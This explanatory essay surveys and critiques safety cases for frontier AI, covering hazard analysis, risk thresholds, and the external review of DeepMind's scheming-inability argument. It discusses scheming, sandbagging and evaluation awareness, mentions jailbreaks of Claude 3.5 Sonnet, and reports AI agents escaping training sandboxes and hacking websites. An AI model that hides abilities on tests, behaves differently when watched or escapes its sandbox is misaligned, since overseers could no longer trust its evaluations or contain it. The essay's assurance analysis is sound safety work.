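# Critiques of safety cases for frontier AI

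## What is a safety case, and why do AI developers want one?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. In Britain, companies that run nuclear plants or offshore oil platforms must produce one for their regulator, and the Ministry of Defence requires one for the equipment it buys. Since about 2024, some researchers, AI companies and government institutes have wanted to apply the method to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The developer of a new model would set out in writing why releasing it (or, in some versions, continuing to train it) carries an acceptably small risk of serious harm. Reviewers would look for flaws in the reasoning, and the people responsible would then decide whether to proceed.

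The proposal to use safety cases for frontier AI belongs to the field of assurance, the work of establishing justified confidence that a system is safe. Some objections to the proposal come from safety engineers who know the method well from other industries.

### The parts of a safety case

In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) divide a safety case into four components: a top claim that defines what "safe" means for the system, an operating context that specifies where and how people will use it, a body of evidence, and an argument that leads from the evidence to the claim. The argument distinguishes a safety case from a collection of test reports. Buhl and colleagues want developers to make a claim about the outcome and explain why the tests support it, rather than only describe a process, such as running the best available tests, or a product, such as a design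 that meets a standard.

Suppose a manufacturer wants to show that an electric kettle is acceptably safe in home kitchens, where it might boil dry, overheat and start a fire. The manufacturer argues that this can happen only if the power stays on after the water boils, and that a switch near the handle cuts the power as soon as steam reaches it. As evidence, it cites 10,000 test boils in which the switch worked every time. Then somebody notices that the testers always closed the lid. With the lid open, the steam escapes, the switch stays cool and the element keeps heating.

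Engineers call such a doubt a defeater, meaning a counter-argument that would undermine a step of the safety case if it were true. The 10,000 test results are still correct, but they don't show that the switch will work in kitchens, because that step relied on the unstated assumption that the lid would be closed. Another 10,000 boils with the lid closed would not resolve the doubt. The manufacturer can add a second cut-out that senses the temperature of the base, or it can narrow the claim to kettles with closed lids, but the narrower claim would not cover people who boil water with the lid open.

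A safety case never amounts to a proof because its claims are open to defeaters. Buhl and colleagues write that evidence gives some reason to believe a claim, but a defeater may later override that reason. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) includes the word "defensible" in its definition, which is useful because anyone who writes a safety case should expect others to challenge it.

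### How much risk is acceptable?

A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a kettle's heating element. Hazard analysis is the systematic search for a system's hazards and the ways each could lead to harm. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, so a rare house fire can pose a greater risk than many scalded fingers. Safeguards reduce risk but rarely eliminate it. The risk that remains after all safeguards is called residual risk, and a named person or body has to accept it.

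British practice sorts risks into three bands. Operators may not run risks in the top band, and risks in the bottom band are so small that nobody need do more about them. Operators must reduce any risk in the middle band until it is "as low as reasonably practicable". British courts ruled in a 1949 coal-mining case that this means adding a safeguard unless its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes, so operators have to explain every safeguard they left out.

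Nobody has settled where the bands lie for AI. In an illustrative sketch, Buhl and colleagues treat a risk as unacceptable if the chance of an event with 1,000 or more deaths reaches one in ten million per year. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, the other founding paper of this literature, give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable ceiling for the chance of a catastrophe while a system is in use. If that period is a year, the two figures differ by a factor of ten thousand. The papers define catastrophe slightly differently and neither depends on its number, but a gap that large suggests how unsettled the top claim still is. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, list the wording of the top claim as an open question. Very low ceilings are also hard to verify, since no one can observe a model for ten million years.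 The lower the ceiling, the more a safety case has to rely on argument rather than direct observation.

### From reactors to oil platforms

Safety cases developed in Britain. Under the Nuclear Installations Act of 1965, a company needed a site licence to run a commercial reactor, and inspectors came to use the licence conditions to require a written demonstration that the plant was safe. Much of the rest of industry followed fixed design rules. A run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s turned opinion against that approach because, as Buhl and colleagues explain, a company that only had to follow rules had little reason to examine the safety of its system as a whole. In the worst offshore accident, on 6 July 1988, gas leaked and exploded on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, killing 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, recommended in 1990 that every offshore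 operator submit a safety case to the regulator, and regulations of 1992 made this law.

### The argument for using the method on AI

Clymer and colleagues first point out that six British industries already present their safety evidence this way. That precedent would be weak support on its own, since a language model is very different from an oil platform. The better argument is that a safety case lets the regulator set the goal and the developer choose the means, which helps when a technology is new. To write a fixed rule, the regulator must already know which precautions work. Hardly anyone knows this for frontier AI, and because the systems change quickly, a rule that was sensible when written may lock in a poor precaution for years.

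A safety case also puts the burden of proof on the developer. Buhl and colleagues want reviewers to assume that the system is unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise. This suits an industry in which a few companies know far more about their models than any official does and can afford the paperwork. If the science is too limited for a developer to explain why its model is safe, the developer has to wait, whereas the same ignorance would favour release if outsiders had to prove danger.

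Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that third parties will find it harder to see whether the regulator has done its job, because a safety case may be long, technical and partly secret, while rules are public and fairly short. Approval also depends on judgement, and the regulator may approve a weak case. They are unsure whether safety cases make it easier or harder for an industry to capture its regulator. On balance, they favour safety cases for the highest-risk systems, with fixed rules wherever people understand a risk well enough to write them.

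As for what a developer would actually argue, Clymer and colleagues begin by having it describe the whole arrangement it wants to deploy, including the models, the other software and the human staff. The developer then replaces the vague promise of "no catastrophe" with specific outcomes it must exclude, for instance that the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) leave the company's servers. It justifies its assumptions about the setting, examines each part of the arrangement separately, and finally looks at what the parts could do in combination. The arguments themselves come in four types:

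- **Inability:** the AI systems could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even without restrictions.
- **Control:** the systems might be capable of it in other conditions, but the monitoring and restrictions around them prevent it.
- **Trustworthiness:** the systems could cause a catastrophe despite those measures, but they reliably behave as their developers intend.
- **Deference:** AI advisers whose judgement is at least as credible as that of human experts vouch that the systems are safe.

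Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move down this list as models grow more powerful. Developers start with inability, where the argument resembles the one for the kettle. A red team, whose job is to attack the system, lists the ways that a user or the model itself could cause the bad outcome. The team then designs proxy tasks, stand-ins chosen so that a model unable to do them could not do the real ones either. Developers train the model on these tasks, so that lack of practice can't explain a failure, and check that it still fails.

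The red team's list is the weak point, because outsiders will keep inventing scaffolding, software that wraps around a model and extends what it can do. Clymer and colleagues admit that a red team is unlikely to find the best scaffolding first. The developer has to argue that its team came close enough to the best, or that it will notice new scaffolding in time to reassess. The later types of argument are harder still. Clymer and colleagues graded sixteen example arguments on practicality, on how much confidence they could give, and on how well they would extend to very powerful systems, and none received full marks on all three.

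### Who has adopted the idea

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a research programme on safety cases. In 2024 it announced a series of "sketches", tentative outlines of how an argument for a particular safety method might go, focused on models more capable than any that then existed. It said at the time that nobody could yet build a full safety case for such models. Buhl and colleagues put it more bluntly in a later AISI post: "we can't yet write full and correct safety cases". AISI studies and promotes safety cases but does not require them.

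Google DeepMind has written safety cases into company policy through Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, found that the framework's April edition was still the newest in late September. The framework sets "critical capability levels", points at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Once a model reaches one, the company's assessment of residual risk "will be informed by a supplemental safety case". The words "informed by" leave the company considerable discretion. When it decides whether the residual risk of misuse is acceptable, Google also considers what rival models can do, reasoning that a release adds little danger if similar models with few safeguards are already public. That is reasonable for misuse, since an attacker can use another model instead. It is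 still a looser standard than "as low as reasonably practicable", under which an oil company could not defend its platform by pointing to the condition of a neighbouring one.

A model that reaches none of Google's thresholds needs no supplemental safety case. Google deems its risk acceptable because the model should lack the necessary capabilities, which is a brief inability argument. *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness*, also from Google, makes a more detailed one. It tests for the reasoning a model would need for scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend, and argues from the results that the Gemini models of the time very likely could not scheme successfully.

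Anthropic's early policy sketch for more capable models included "affirmative cases", as AISI noted in 2024. The clearest sign of the company's current practice is its *Risk Report* (August 2026). The part on misalignment, the danger that a model acts on aims its developer did not intend, is structured like a safety case. It sets out a core argument and eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the company's own analysis of the threats is sufficient. The limitations section that follows is much like a list of defeaters that Anthropic could not rule out. One is that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be under test, may be more common than the company believes.

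OpenAI took up the idea later and applies it at an earlier stage, during training. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of capability adds its own complexity. By November, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company was introducing safety cases, though this does not by itself mean that it had met the standard it described in September.

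### What the proponents concede

Buhl and colleagues list three unsolved problems with safety cases. First, there is no established way to write one for a system that is opaque even to its makers and that people can use for almost anything, and experts disagree about how much confidence the existing tests deserve. Second, more dangerous future systems will be harder to assure. Once a model has dangerous capabilities, developers can no longer argue that it is safe because it lacks them, and the safeguards they would have to rely on instead have so far proved easy to get around. Third, few people in 2024 had the expertise, time, access and independence needed to find the flaws in a safety case. Buhl and colleagues warn that if developers and governments leave these problems alone, using safety cases "may be inadvisable", because people could come to rely on unreliable or biased conclusions.

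Both sides therefore agree that the method is immature, and disagree about what follows. Buhl and colleagues think developers should start writing safety cases now and learn from doing so, while decision-makers wait before relying on the results. They do not see the second problem as an objection to the method, because if nobody can write an adequate case for a dangerous model, nobody should deploy it. This reply is strong if companies hold back when the argument fails, but much weaker if they use a half-finished safety case to justify going ahead.

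Critics question whether the engineering groundwork for safety cases exists at all, which the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf doubts. They also question whether the evidence, most of it from tests that developers run on their own models, can support such large claims. Finally, they question whether writing a safety case makes a system any safer, given that the RAF's Nimrod aircraft had one when it caught fire and crashed over Afghanistan in 2006.

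## Is the engineering groundwork there for general-purpose AI?

Engineers do most of the work behind a safety case before they can finish writing it. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) divide that work into eight steps, using an aircraft's autopilot as their example. Both have worked on critical software for decades and were among the first to propose structured safety cases.

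The engineers start by describing the autopilot's environment: the aircraft, the weather, the sensors and how often they fail, and the pilots. They state what the autopilot must do there, such as hold an altitude. They search for hazards, write safety requirements to deal with them, and check that the requirements cover every hazard. Then they specify how the autopilot will work, build it, and verify that it meets the requirements. The eighth step is the safety case, an argument that the other seven were good enough.

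All seven steps are hard for a general-purpose model. Nobody knows in enough detail how a learned model works, so specification and verification are hard. The model will also end up in products its developer has never seen, which makes the first five steps hard too.

Much of the discussion about assuring AI concerns testing, which is part of verification. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure of verification, even though the methods are mostly code reviews and tests. The failures came earlier, from safety requirements that missed or mishandled a hazard. Before the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the engineers had not dealt with the danger of the flight-control software acting on data from one faulty sensor. If AI is like aviation, better tests alone would not fix the more dangerous problem of flawed safety requirements.

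### Where does the system end?

An autopilot's engineers know which aircraft it will fly and that a trained pilot will supervise it. The developer of a chatbot that can browse the web, run code and send email isn't told whether a customer is using it to plan a holiday or has connected it to the company payroll. The same numerical error could spoil a day in the first case and leave a thousand people unpaid in the second.

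Safety engineers begin with a system model, a description of the system they are assuring, including its tools, users, safeguards and surroundings. The US aviation regulator, for example, certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers, but never software on its own. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, add that aviation has no generic test for all kinds of vehicle, because the requirements depend on where the vehicle will operate. Heidy Khlaaf worked on safety-critical software, including software for nuclear plants, before joining the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry.

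In a 2023 report for the security firm Trail of Bits, Khlaaf proposed that AI developers borrow a practice from makers of self-driving cars, who define the roads, weather and speeds in which a car may drive itself. This definition is called an "operational design domain". A developer could similarly limit a payroll chatbot to one company, certain files and payments up to a set amount. If a product has a definite job, failing to set such limits is neglect. The drawback is that limits make a general-purpose model less attractive commercially, since much of its appeal is that nobody has to say in advance what it is for.

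No one knows how to draw such a boundary around a model that anybody can use for anything. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest working through a set of representative applications in detail, which is sensible but misses risks that arise only in other uses. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) offers another partial answer. Some behaviours, such as hiding abilities during tests or undermining human oversight, are worrying in every setting. Developers can look for these in the model itself, and assess the rest of the risk once they know where someone will use it.

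### Which hazards count?

Engineers have standard techniques for finding hazards, such as an autopilot pushing the nose down without a command. In fault tree analysis, they start from an accident and work back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. In failure modes and effects analysis, they take each part and ask what would happen if it failed. Khlaaf and Myers West criticize AI developers for substituting red-teaming for these techniques, because it finds harmful outputs without relating them to any particular use.

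The standard techniques would work for much of the chatbot. An analyst can ask what happens if the email tool, the payroll connection, the access rights or the manager who approves payments fails, or if the model misuses one of them. The techniques are harder to apply to the model itself, because it has no list of parts with known ways of failing.

Khlaaf does not think this makes hazard analysis hopeless. In 2022 she and four co-authors published a hazard analysis framework for language models that write code, which are narrower than today's chatbots but still flexible. The 2025 paper cites that framework as a sign that systematic safety thinking can improve capability tests. She objects to developers presenting those tests as the hazard analysis itself.

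Nuclear engineers also face an endless range of possible events. They choose justified worst cases, such as the largest credible tsunami, and design for those. This works because a plant that withstands the largest wave will withstand smaller ones. Chatbot harms don't fall on a single scale, so a model that refuses to help with a nerve agent may still mislead a patient about a drug dose. Bloomfield and Rushby suspect it would be hard to list enough worst cases for AI, and no known method solves this problem.

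Even with a complete list, someone would have to decide which items matter. Feakins and colleagues give the example of a developer who has given a model a subtly wrong goal. That might count as a hazard from the start, or only once it could cause billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths, the level at which Clymer and colleagues start to call harm catastrophic. A safety case about catastrophes can overlook a model that flatters its users into bad decisions. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly worry that a minor harm may become intolerable when it affects a very large number of people. Developers could fix this today by keeping a hazard log, a running list of each hazard and who must deal with it. Feakins and colleagues think the reports companies publish with new models already contain most of the material for one.

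### Who decides how safe is safe enough?

Autopilot engineers aim to keep the probability of a catastrophic failure below one in a billion per flight hour, which is low enough that nobody expects one in the lifetime of all aircraft of that type. Chatbot developers have no such limit, and the example limits in the founding papers on AI safety cases differ widely.

Khlaaf and Myers West regard this as the central failure. They cite Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on civil nuclear power. Starr proposed that nuclear power should expose people to no more risk than they accept in everyday life, at most about 100 deaths a year per million people. He also thought that in a democracy engineers should measure risks and let others decide which ones to accept. Nobody has held a debate about which risks to accept from AI, and Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI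 companies and safety organisations have set their own tolerances instead. They call the result "safety revisionism", in which developers keep the established terms of safety engineering but give them vaguer meanings.

Part of this criticism is about safety cases specifically. An early version of Google's framework spoke of a robustness target "set based on a safety case", which Khlaaf and Myers West consider backwards. They argue that society's tolerance for risk should determine the target, and the safety case should then show that the system meets it. They also object to top-level claims about "large-scale catastrophe" that include no definition of the phrase and no number. And they fear that the term "safety case" may lead military risk managers to assume that a system with one has met military standards.

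The first complaint is partly out of date, because Google now uses a safety case to inform its judgement of residual risk, which is closer to the usual order. The second is fair to the company policies it quotes but less fair to Clymer and colleagues, who do give rough numbers. None of this criticism rejects safety cases as such. Khlaaf and Myers West even defend the method against the old charge that it encourages people to look only for confirming evidence, arguing that engineers already use defeaters to counter this.

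The rest of their paper is about AI safety claims in general, mostly in military use. They argue that tests of alignment and capability reveal little about whether a system is fit for a particular job, and that talk of an arms race with China serves to excuse lower standards. They also dismiss worries about models acting on their own as speculative, which now looks less convincing. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reports that by September 2026, AI agents from leading companies had escaped their training sandboxes and hacked into external websites. The same article supports Khlaaf and Myers West on who decides, since experts and former government evaluators told its reporter that the companies seem to want to set the terms of their own safety protocols.

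A method for setting risk thresholds exists. In Britain, a public inquiry into nuclear safety shaped how the safety regulator decides which risks people should tolerate. The process can take years or decades, as Khlaaf and Myers West acknowledge, and hardly anyone has begun it for AI. Even if a parliament adopted a threshold of one in a billion, no developer could show that its chatbot met it, because current tests give very low confidence and, as Bloomfield and Rushby put it, the field lacks theories that lead "from something measured to something useful".

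Extreme harms raise a further problem. Engineers calculate risk by multiplying probability by severity, and Feakins and colleagues point out that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing human extinction, the severity would seem to be infinite. They hope to ease this problem with the British rule on grossly disproportionate costs. This seems unlikely to help, because no cost is disproportionate to an infinite harm. Read literally, the rule would require every possible safeguard, including never releasing the model.

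### Building safety in

Once engineers have identified a hazard and a tolerable level of risk, they can derive a safety requirement and design for it. Habli and colleagues show this with a satellite that uses a neural network to detect wildfires. One hazard is that the emergency services miss a fire, so the engineers required the system to find 95% of the active fires its instrument captures, place each within 200 metres of its true position, and raise the alarm within three hours of the fire starting.

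Their medical example goes further, because the hazard analysis changed how the model was trained. Researchers had trained a model to recommend doses for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A large, sudden change in the dose of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, can seriously harm a patient. Doctors made such changes in 3% of the cases studied, whereas the model recommended them in 35%. The researchers added a penalty for large changes to the training objective, gave the model information about the previous dose, and trained it again. The rate fell to 8%, which is still more than double the doctors' rate, but the improvement shows that hazard analysis can guide the design of a system that learns.

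The payroll chatbot would allow something similar. One requirement might be that no payment leaves the company without a manager's approval, and a small separate program, called a guard, could enforce it however the model behaved. Guards work well when an answer is easier to check than to produce. But a guard enforcing "Never give harmful advice" would need to understand medicine, law and the user's circumstances about as well as the chatbot does. For requirements of that kind, there is no known way to reach the confidence that aviation demands.

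In 2024 Bloomfield and Rushby found no mention of guards in the company and national frameworks they examined. The usual remedy was to adjust the model itself, which they compared to a fox guarding a henhouse. The companies have since added more protections around the model. OpenAI now describes sandboxes during research, close monitoring when its own staff use a model, and separate protections after release. These are the beginnings of defence in depth, the engineering practice of layering protections so that one failure does not lead to disaster.

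Feakins and colleagues make the broader complaint that most published work on AI safety cases starts when the model is finished and argues that it is safe because tests found no serious enough problems. People trust aircraft engines mainly because engineers made careful decisions throughout their development, though the engines also undergo tests such as simulated bird strikes. An AI developer could likewise explain why it removed certain material on biological weapons from the training data, or why it rejected a design that would have made the model's reasoning harder to read. A safety case that starts when the model is finished can't influence these decisions, and Feakins and colleagues warn that it may become "paper safety", documents that record a conclusion already reached without testing it.

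This is the clearest case of neglect, since developers make these decisions anyway and could write down their reasons as they go. The practice has begun to change, with OpenAI publishing initial guidelines for the safety cases it wants during training. They cover technical safeguards, working practices and the investigation of incidents of model misbehavior. A safety case made during training can still lead a developer to stop or alter the run. Feakins and colleagues would also want the safety case to cover choices made before the run begins.

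### How much carries over from other industries?

Feakins and colleagues also reconstruct the reasoning by which AI researchers adopted safety cases: safety-critical industries have used them, those industries have techniques that would help with frontier AI, and so developers of frontier AI should use safety cases too. This inference holds only if some of the techniques carry over. If AI researchers adopt the name without the techniques, they can't cite the record of reactors and oil platforms as support.

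The condition as stated is easy to meet, and Feakins and colleagues grant that the researchers intend to meet it. Clymer and colleagues, for instance, use goal structuring notation, a standard type of diagram that shows how claims depend on one another. Precedent is also not the only argument for safety cases, since putting the burden of proof on the developer would be a good idea even if oil companies had never written them. The criticism is better understood as a matter of degree, because a safety case should reassure people less the more of the engineering its developer skips.

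Their criticisms of the published sketches vary in strength. A serious one is that, in one template, the claim that a model poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument to explain why the evidence is enough. They also fault Clymer and colleagues for recommending that reviewers read a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. The Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. But Bloomfield and Rushby, who know the field at least as well as these critics, recommend something very similar called counter-cases, so this looks like a dispute among safety engineers rather than a beginner's mistake.

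Feakins and colleagues also criticise *Safety Cases: A scalable approach to Frontier AI safety* (Hilton, Buhl and colleagues, 2025), a paper from AISI. They read it as implying that arguments about a company's organisation and culture matter only for less capable models. They think the reverse is more plausible, since people who can't see inside a dangerous system depend more on the organisation that runs it. They also object to the paper's proposal for a separate safety case for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, because it would break up a process whose stages affect one another. However, the York engineers divide their own BIG argument into modules, so whether someone traces the connections between the parts must matter more than the division itself.

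Feakins and colleagues sketch an alternative argument, whose top claim is that a frontier system does not lead to catastrophic impact. They consider two hazardous events: the model deceives its developers about its goals, or it helps someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. For each event, the argument covers controls during development, at deployment and afterwards, with evidence supporting each branch.

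The reasoning on weapons starts with the model learning dangerous material from training data that is too large to filter completely. Developers therefore train the model on human feedback to refuse dangerous requests. Because this is imperfect, they add "deliberative alignment", which teaches the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. A named person then decides whether to accept the remaining risk, along with side effects such as a greater tendency to flatter users.

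The sketch puts the parts in the right order and makes somebody responsible for the residual risk, but it includes no estimate of how large that risk is. On deception, Feakins and colleagues cite a result from OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for scheming, in which deliberative alignment cut the rate of scheming from over 10% to under 1%. Industrial engineers grade protective functions on four "safety integrity levels". The lowest level requires cutting risk by a factor of 10 to 100, and the highest by a factor of at least 10,000. The cut in scheming would probably meet the lowest level, if a rate measured in tests were a fair guide to real use.

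### Repair or rejection?

Proponents concede many of the gaps. In their AISI post, Buhl and colleagues list open questions that include which notation suits frontier AI, how to quantify confidence in an argument, and how far test results generalise. AISI had already acknowledged in 2024 that a safety case for far more capable models would have to assume the results of experiments nobody had yet run. Proponents reply that writing safety case sketches exposes such assumptions while there is still time to investigate them.

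The York group has gone furthest in trying to repair the method. Its BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument has several layers. At the top, developers justify how a system's benefits and risks are distributed among different people. The next layer is a safety argument for the whole system in its setting, based on its hazards. The argument about the model itself is below that. For general-purpose models, Habli and colleagues adapt the scheme of Clymer and colleagues for this lower layer, with arguments ranging from the model's inability to cause serious harm to trust in AI advisers. They also insist that developers define terms such as "unacceptable outcomes".

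In a footnote, Khlaaf and Myers West object that the BIG argument still lacks concrete risk thresholds and leaves AI advisers to judge what risk is acceptable. They are right about the thresholds. The second objection seems overstated, because the argument's top layer gives the people affected, or their representatives, a say over acceptable risk. The disagreement is partly one of attitude. Khlaaf doubts safety cases as AI developers now practise them and wants developers to meet existing standards, while the York engineers think developers can improve what they have begun.

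The repair is most convincing for systems with a definite purpose, such as the wildfire satellite and the sepsis model, where engineers can trace a hazard down to the training data. It is least convincing for the general-purpose model. Habli and colleagues' main example of evidence for that model is a set of tests that British and American government institutes ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. In those tests, jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) led the model to assist with potentially harmful requests.

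## Can the evidence support the claims, and can outsiders check it?

One successful jailbreak shows that a model's safeguards can fail. Showing that a model is safe takes far more testing, because a clean test record may only mean that the testers have not found the failure yet.

Suppose a model has a fixed probability p of failing each trial, and the trials are independent and representative of real use. The probability of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, which is about 3/n for large n. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, which would mean 3,000 failures a day for a chatbot that handles a million requests daily. To claim a rate below one in a million, a developer would need about 3 million trials without a failure.

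Littlewood and Strigini studied this problem for conventional software in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They showed that if testing is the only evidence, a program that has run for some time without failing has only about an even chance of running that long again without failing. Testers would therefore need about a billion hours, or more than 100,000 years, to show that software meets the autopilot standard of one failure in a billion hours.

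Aircraft makers meet the standard because they have evidence besides tests, which could never certify an aircraft on their own. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby explain that classical assurance depends on a near-complete understanding of how critical components behave, which they consider infeasible for machine learning. An AI developer therefore has to rely more heavily on tests than an aircraft maker does.

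The 3/n formula also makes the developer's model look safer than the tests justify. A thousand prompts that one team wrote around one theme may provide only as much evidence as a few dozen independent trials. People who want to misuse a model keep trying until something works, so their requests aren't a random sample.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness undermines the assumption that tests represent real use, and running more of the same trials does not fix this. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 100 out of 1,000 models are dangerous, and that safe models pass a certain test 95% of the time. If dangerous models pass only 10% of the time, then 855 safe models and 10 dangerous ones pass, so a model that passes has about a 1.2% chance of being dangerous. But if dangerous models usually recognise the test and behave well, so that 90% of them pass, a model that passes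 has about a 9.5% chance of being dangerous, compared with 10% before the test.

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. This figure does not measure how many dangerous models would pass, which is the number that matters in the calculation. A model that suspected a test everywhere, even in real use, might behave equally well in both, so the danger comes from a model that can tell them apart. But at 96%, a developer can hardly assume that its model was unaware of the test, and has to argue that the awareness made no difference.

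METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had raised the same doubt in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk was very low, though not negligible. It disagreed mainly about how sensitive Anthropic's alignment assessment was, because the model's awareness of being evaluated might have weakened the results. The assessment had also missed some minor misbehaviour, so METR thought there could be more.

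### The review of DeepMind's argument

Google DeepMind's *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness* argues from two claims that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. The first is that a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness, or some understanding of what it is and its setting. The second is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities, for which the paper cites the model's results on proxy tasks. The conclusion depends on both claims, so if a model could do severe harm without having both abilities, the argument would fail even if the test results were flawless.

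*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes how six outsiders reviewed this argument, each working about a day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months in all. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified its top claim before they began and could comment on a draft near the end. They used Assurance 2.0, a method for finding defeaters in a safety case, which Bloomfield, a co-author of the paper, developed with Rushby. To counter the confirmation bias of people who write their own safety cases, the reviewers set out to show that the system was not safe.

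The reviewers had trouble establishing what DeepMind was claiming because its argument did not define "severe harm". DeepMind had written elsewhere that society should decide which harms are severe. The reviewers thought the developer has to define the term until society does. They defined it themselves as a single incident that causes losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties.

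DeepMind had also published no system model, so the reviewers could not tell whether the claim covered only the language model or also its tools, memory and surrounding software. The claim referred to "internal deployment", which might mean use by one research team or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. DeepMind had not published a hazard analysis either, a general gap that safety engineers complain about, though it may have had one internally.

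The reviewers then looked for counterexamples to the first branch, which DeepMind had supported partly with the premise that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. Two incidents served as counterexamples, and neither required exceptional stealth. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes, losing the firm over $460 million.

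Knight Capital's loss falls short of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold. The losses from CrowdStrike's update exceed it, since Barrett and colleagues put them at $2 billion or more in Britain alone. Because the premise uses the word "cannot", one counter-example is enough to refute it. DeepMind could answer that both incidents were accidents, whereas its argument concerned harm that a model pursues covertly. That would be fair, but DeepMind would then need a narrower premise and evidence for it. The reviewers found that DeepMind supported the existing premise only with a short analogy to human employees.

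The second branch fared somewhat better. For each set of tests, the reviewers asked whether the tasks were good stand-ins for the ability being tested, whether the model had clearly done badly on them, and how far the results would carry over to real use. They judged that the results moderately supported the narrow claims, such as that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks. The results only weakly supported the broad claims that the model lacked the stealth and situational awareness that would matter in deployment, partly because DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could.

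Barrett and colleagues also praise DeepMind for releasing the tests and for making an argument that is unusually explicit about its structure and possible defeaters. They think the gaps "reflect the current state of the field" and are not peculiar to DeepMind. They judged the argument by the standard for a deployment decision, but admit they did not know whether Google had used it for one or had written it only as research. If it was only research, the missing hazard analysis is easier to excuse.

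The review is good evidence that outsiders can find serious flaws in a safety case from the published text alone. But the reviewers spent much of their time reconstructing material that DeepMind could have supplied. They say that with closer contact they might have sent the argument back early and asked for what was missing. Their paper appeared in April 2026, when Gemini 2.5 Pro was about a year old.

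### Why test results say little about goals

Under Assurance 2.0, reviewers should check any established theory that a safety case borrows to explain why a certain kind of evidence supports a certain kind of claim. For example, an engineer can use such a theory to work out what load a bridge will bear from tests on samples of steel. DeepMind cited no outside theory, so Barrett and colleagues had none to check. A developer arguing that its model has safe goals would also have no accepted theory to cite.

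The difficulty arises because training adjusts a model's weights to make its outputs score better. Suppose one model's goal is to give true answers and another's is to give answers its raters will approve of. The two behave the same way wherever raters can spot a false answer and differ only where raters can't, so their scores don't show which model is which. Researchers can look inside a model for clues, but nobody can yet read its goals from its weights reliably enough for a safety case. UK AISI said in December 2026 that developers "cannot yet guarantee that these systems will always behave as intended".

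Without a theory, developers rely on experience. Anthropic argues in its August risk report that its record with earlier models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the new ones. That is reasonable to the extent that the new models resemble the old ones, but Anthropic acknowledges as one limitation that a model's capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

### Inability arguments expire

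An inability argument does not depend on the model's goals, but it holds only while the model lacks the relevant abilities. Barrett and colleagues point out that developers are working towards some of the abilities whose absence DeepMind relied on, because a model that understands its situation is a more useful product. They want every such safety case to specify what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

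METR ran into this problem when it tested Claude Mythos 5 before its release in June 2026. METR (2026) reports giving the model 38 of its hardest software tasks, in the hope of quickly finding an upper limit to its abilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had previously tested had solved, and METR could not establish a limit from the tasks alone. It still judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. METR based that judgment partly on trends in earlier models and on information from Anthropic, which made the inability argument partly a forecast.

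Anthropic's own tests have the same problem. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, notes that the company's best task-based tests for automated research have saturated, meaning models now score too close to the top for the tests to measure further progress. Anthropic also raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

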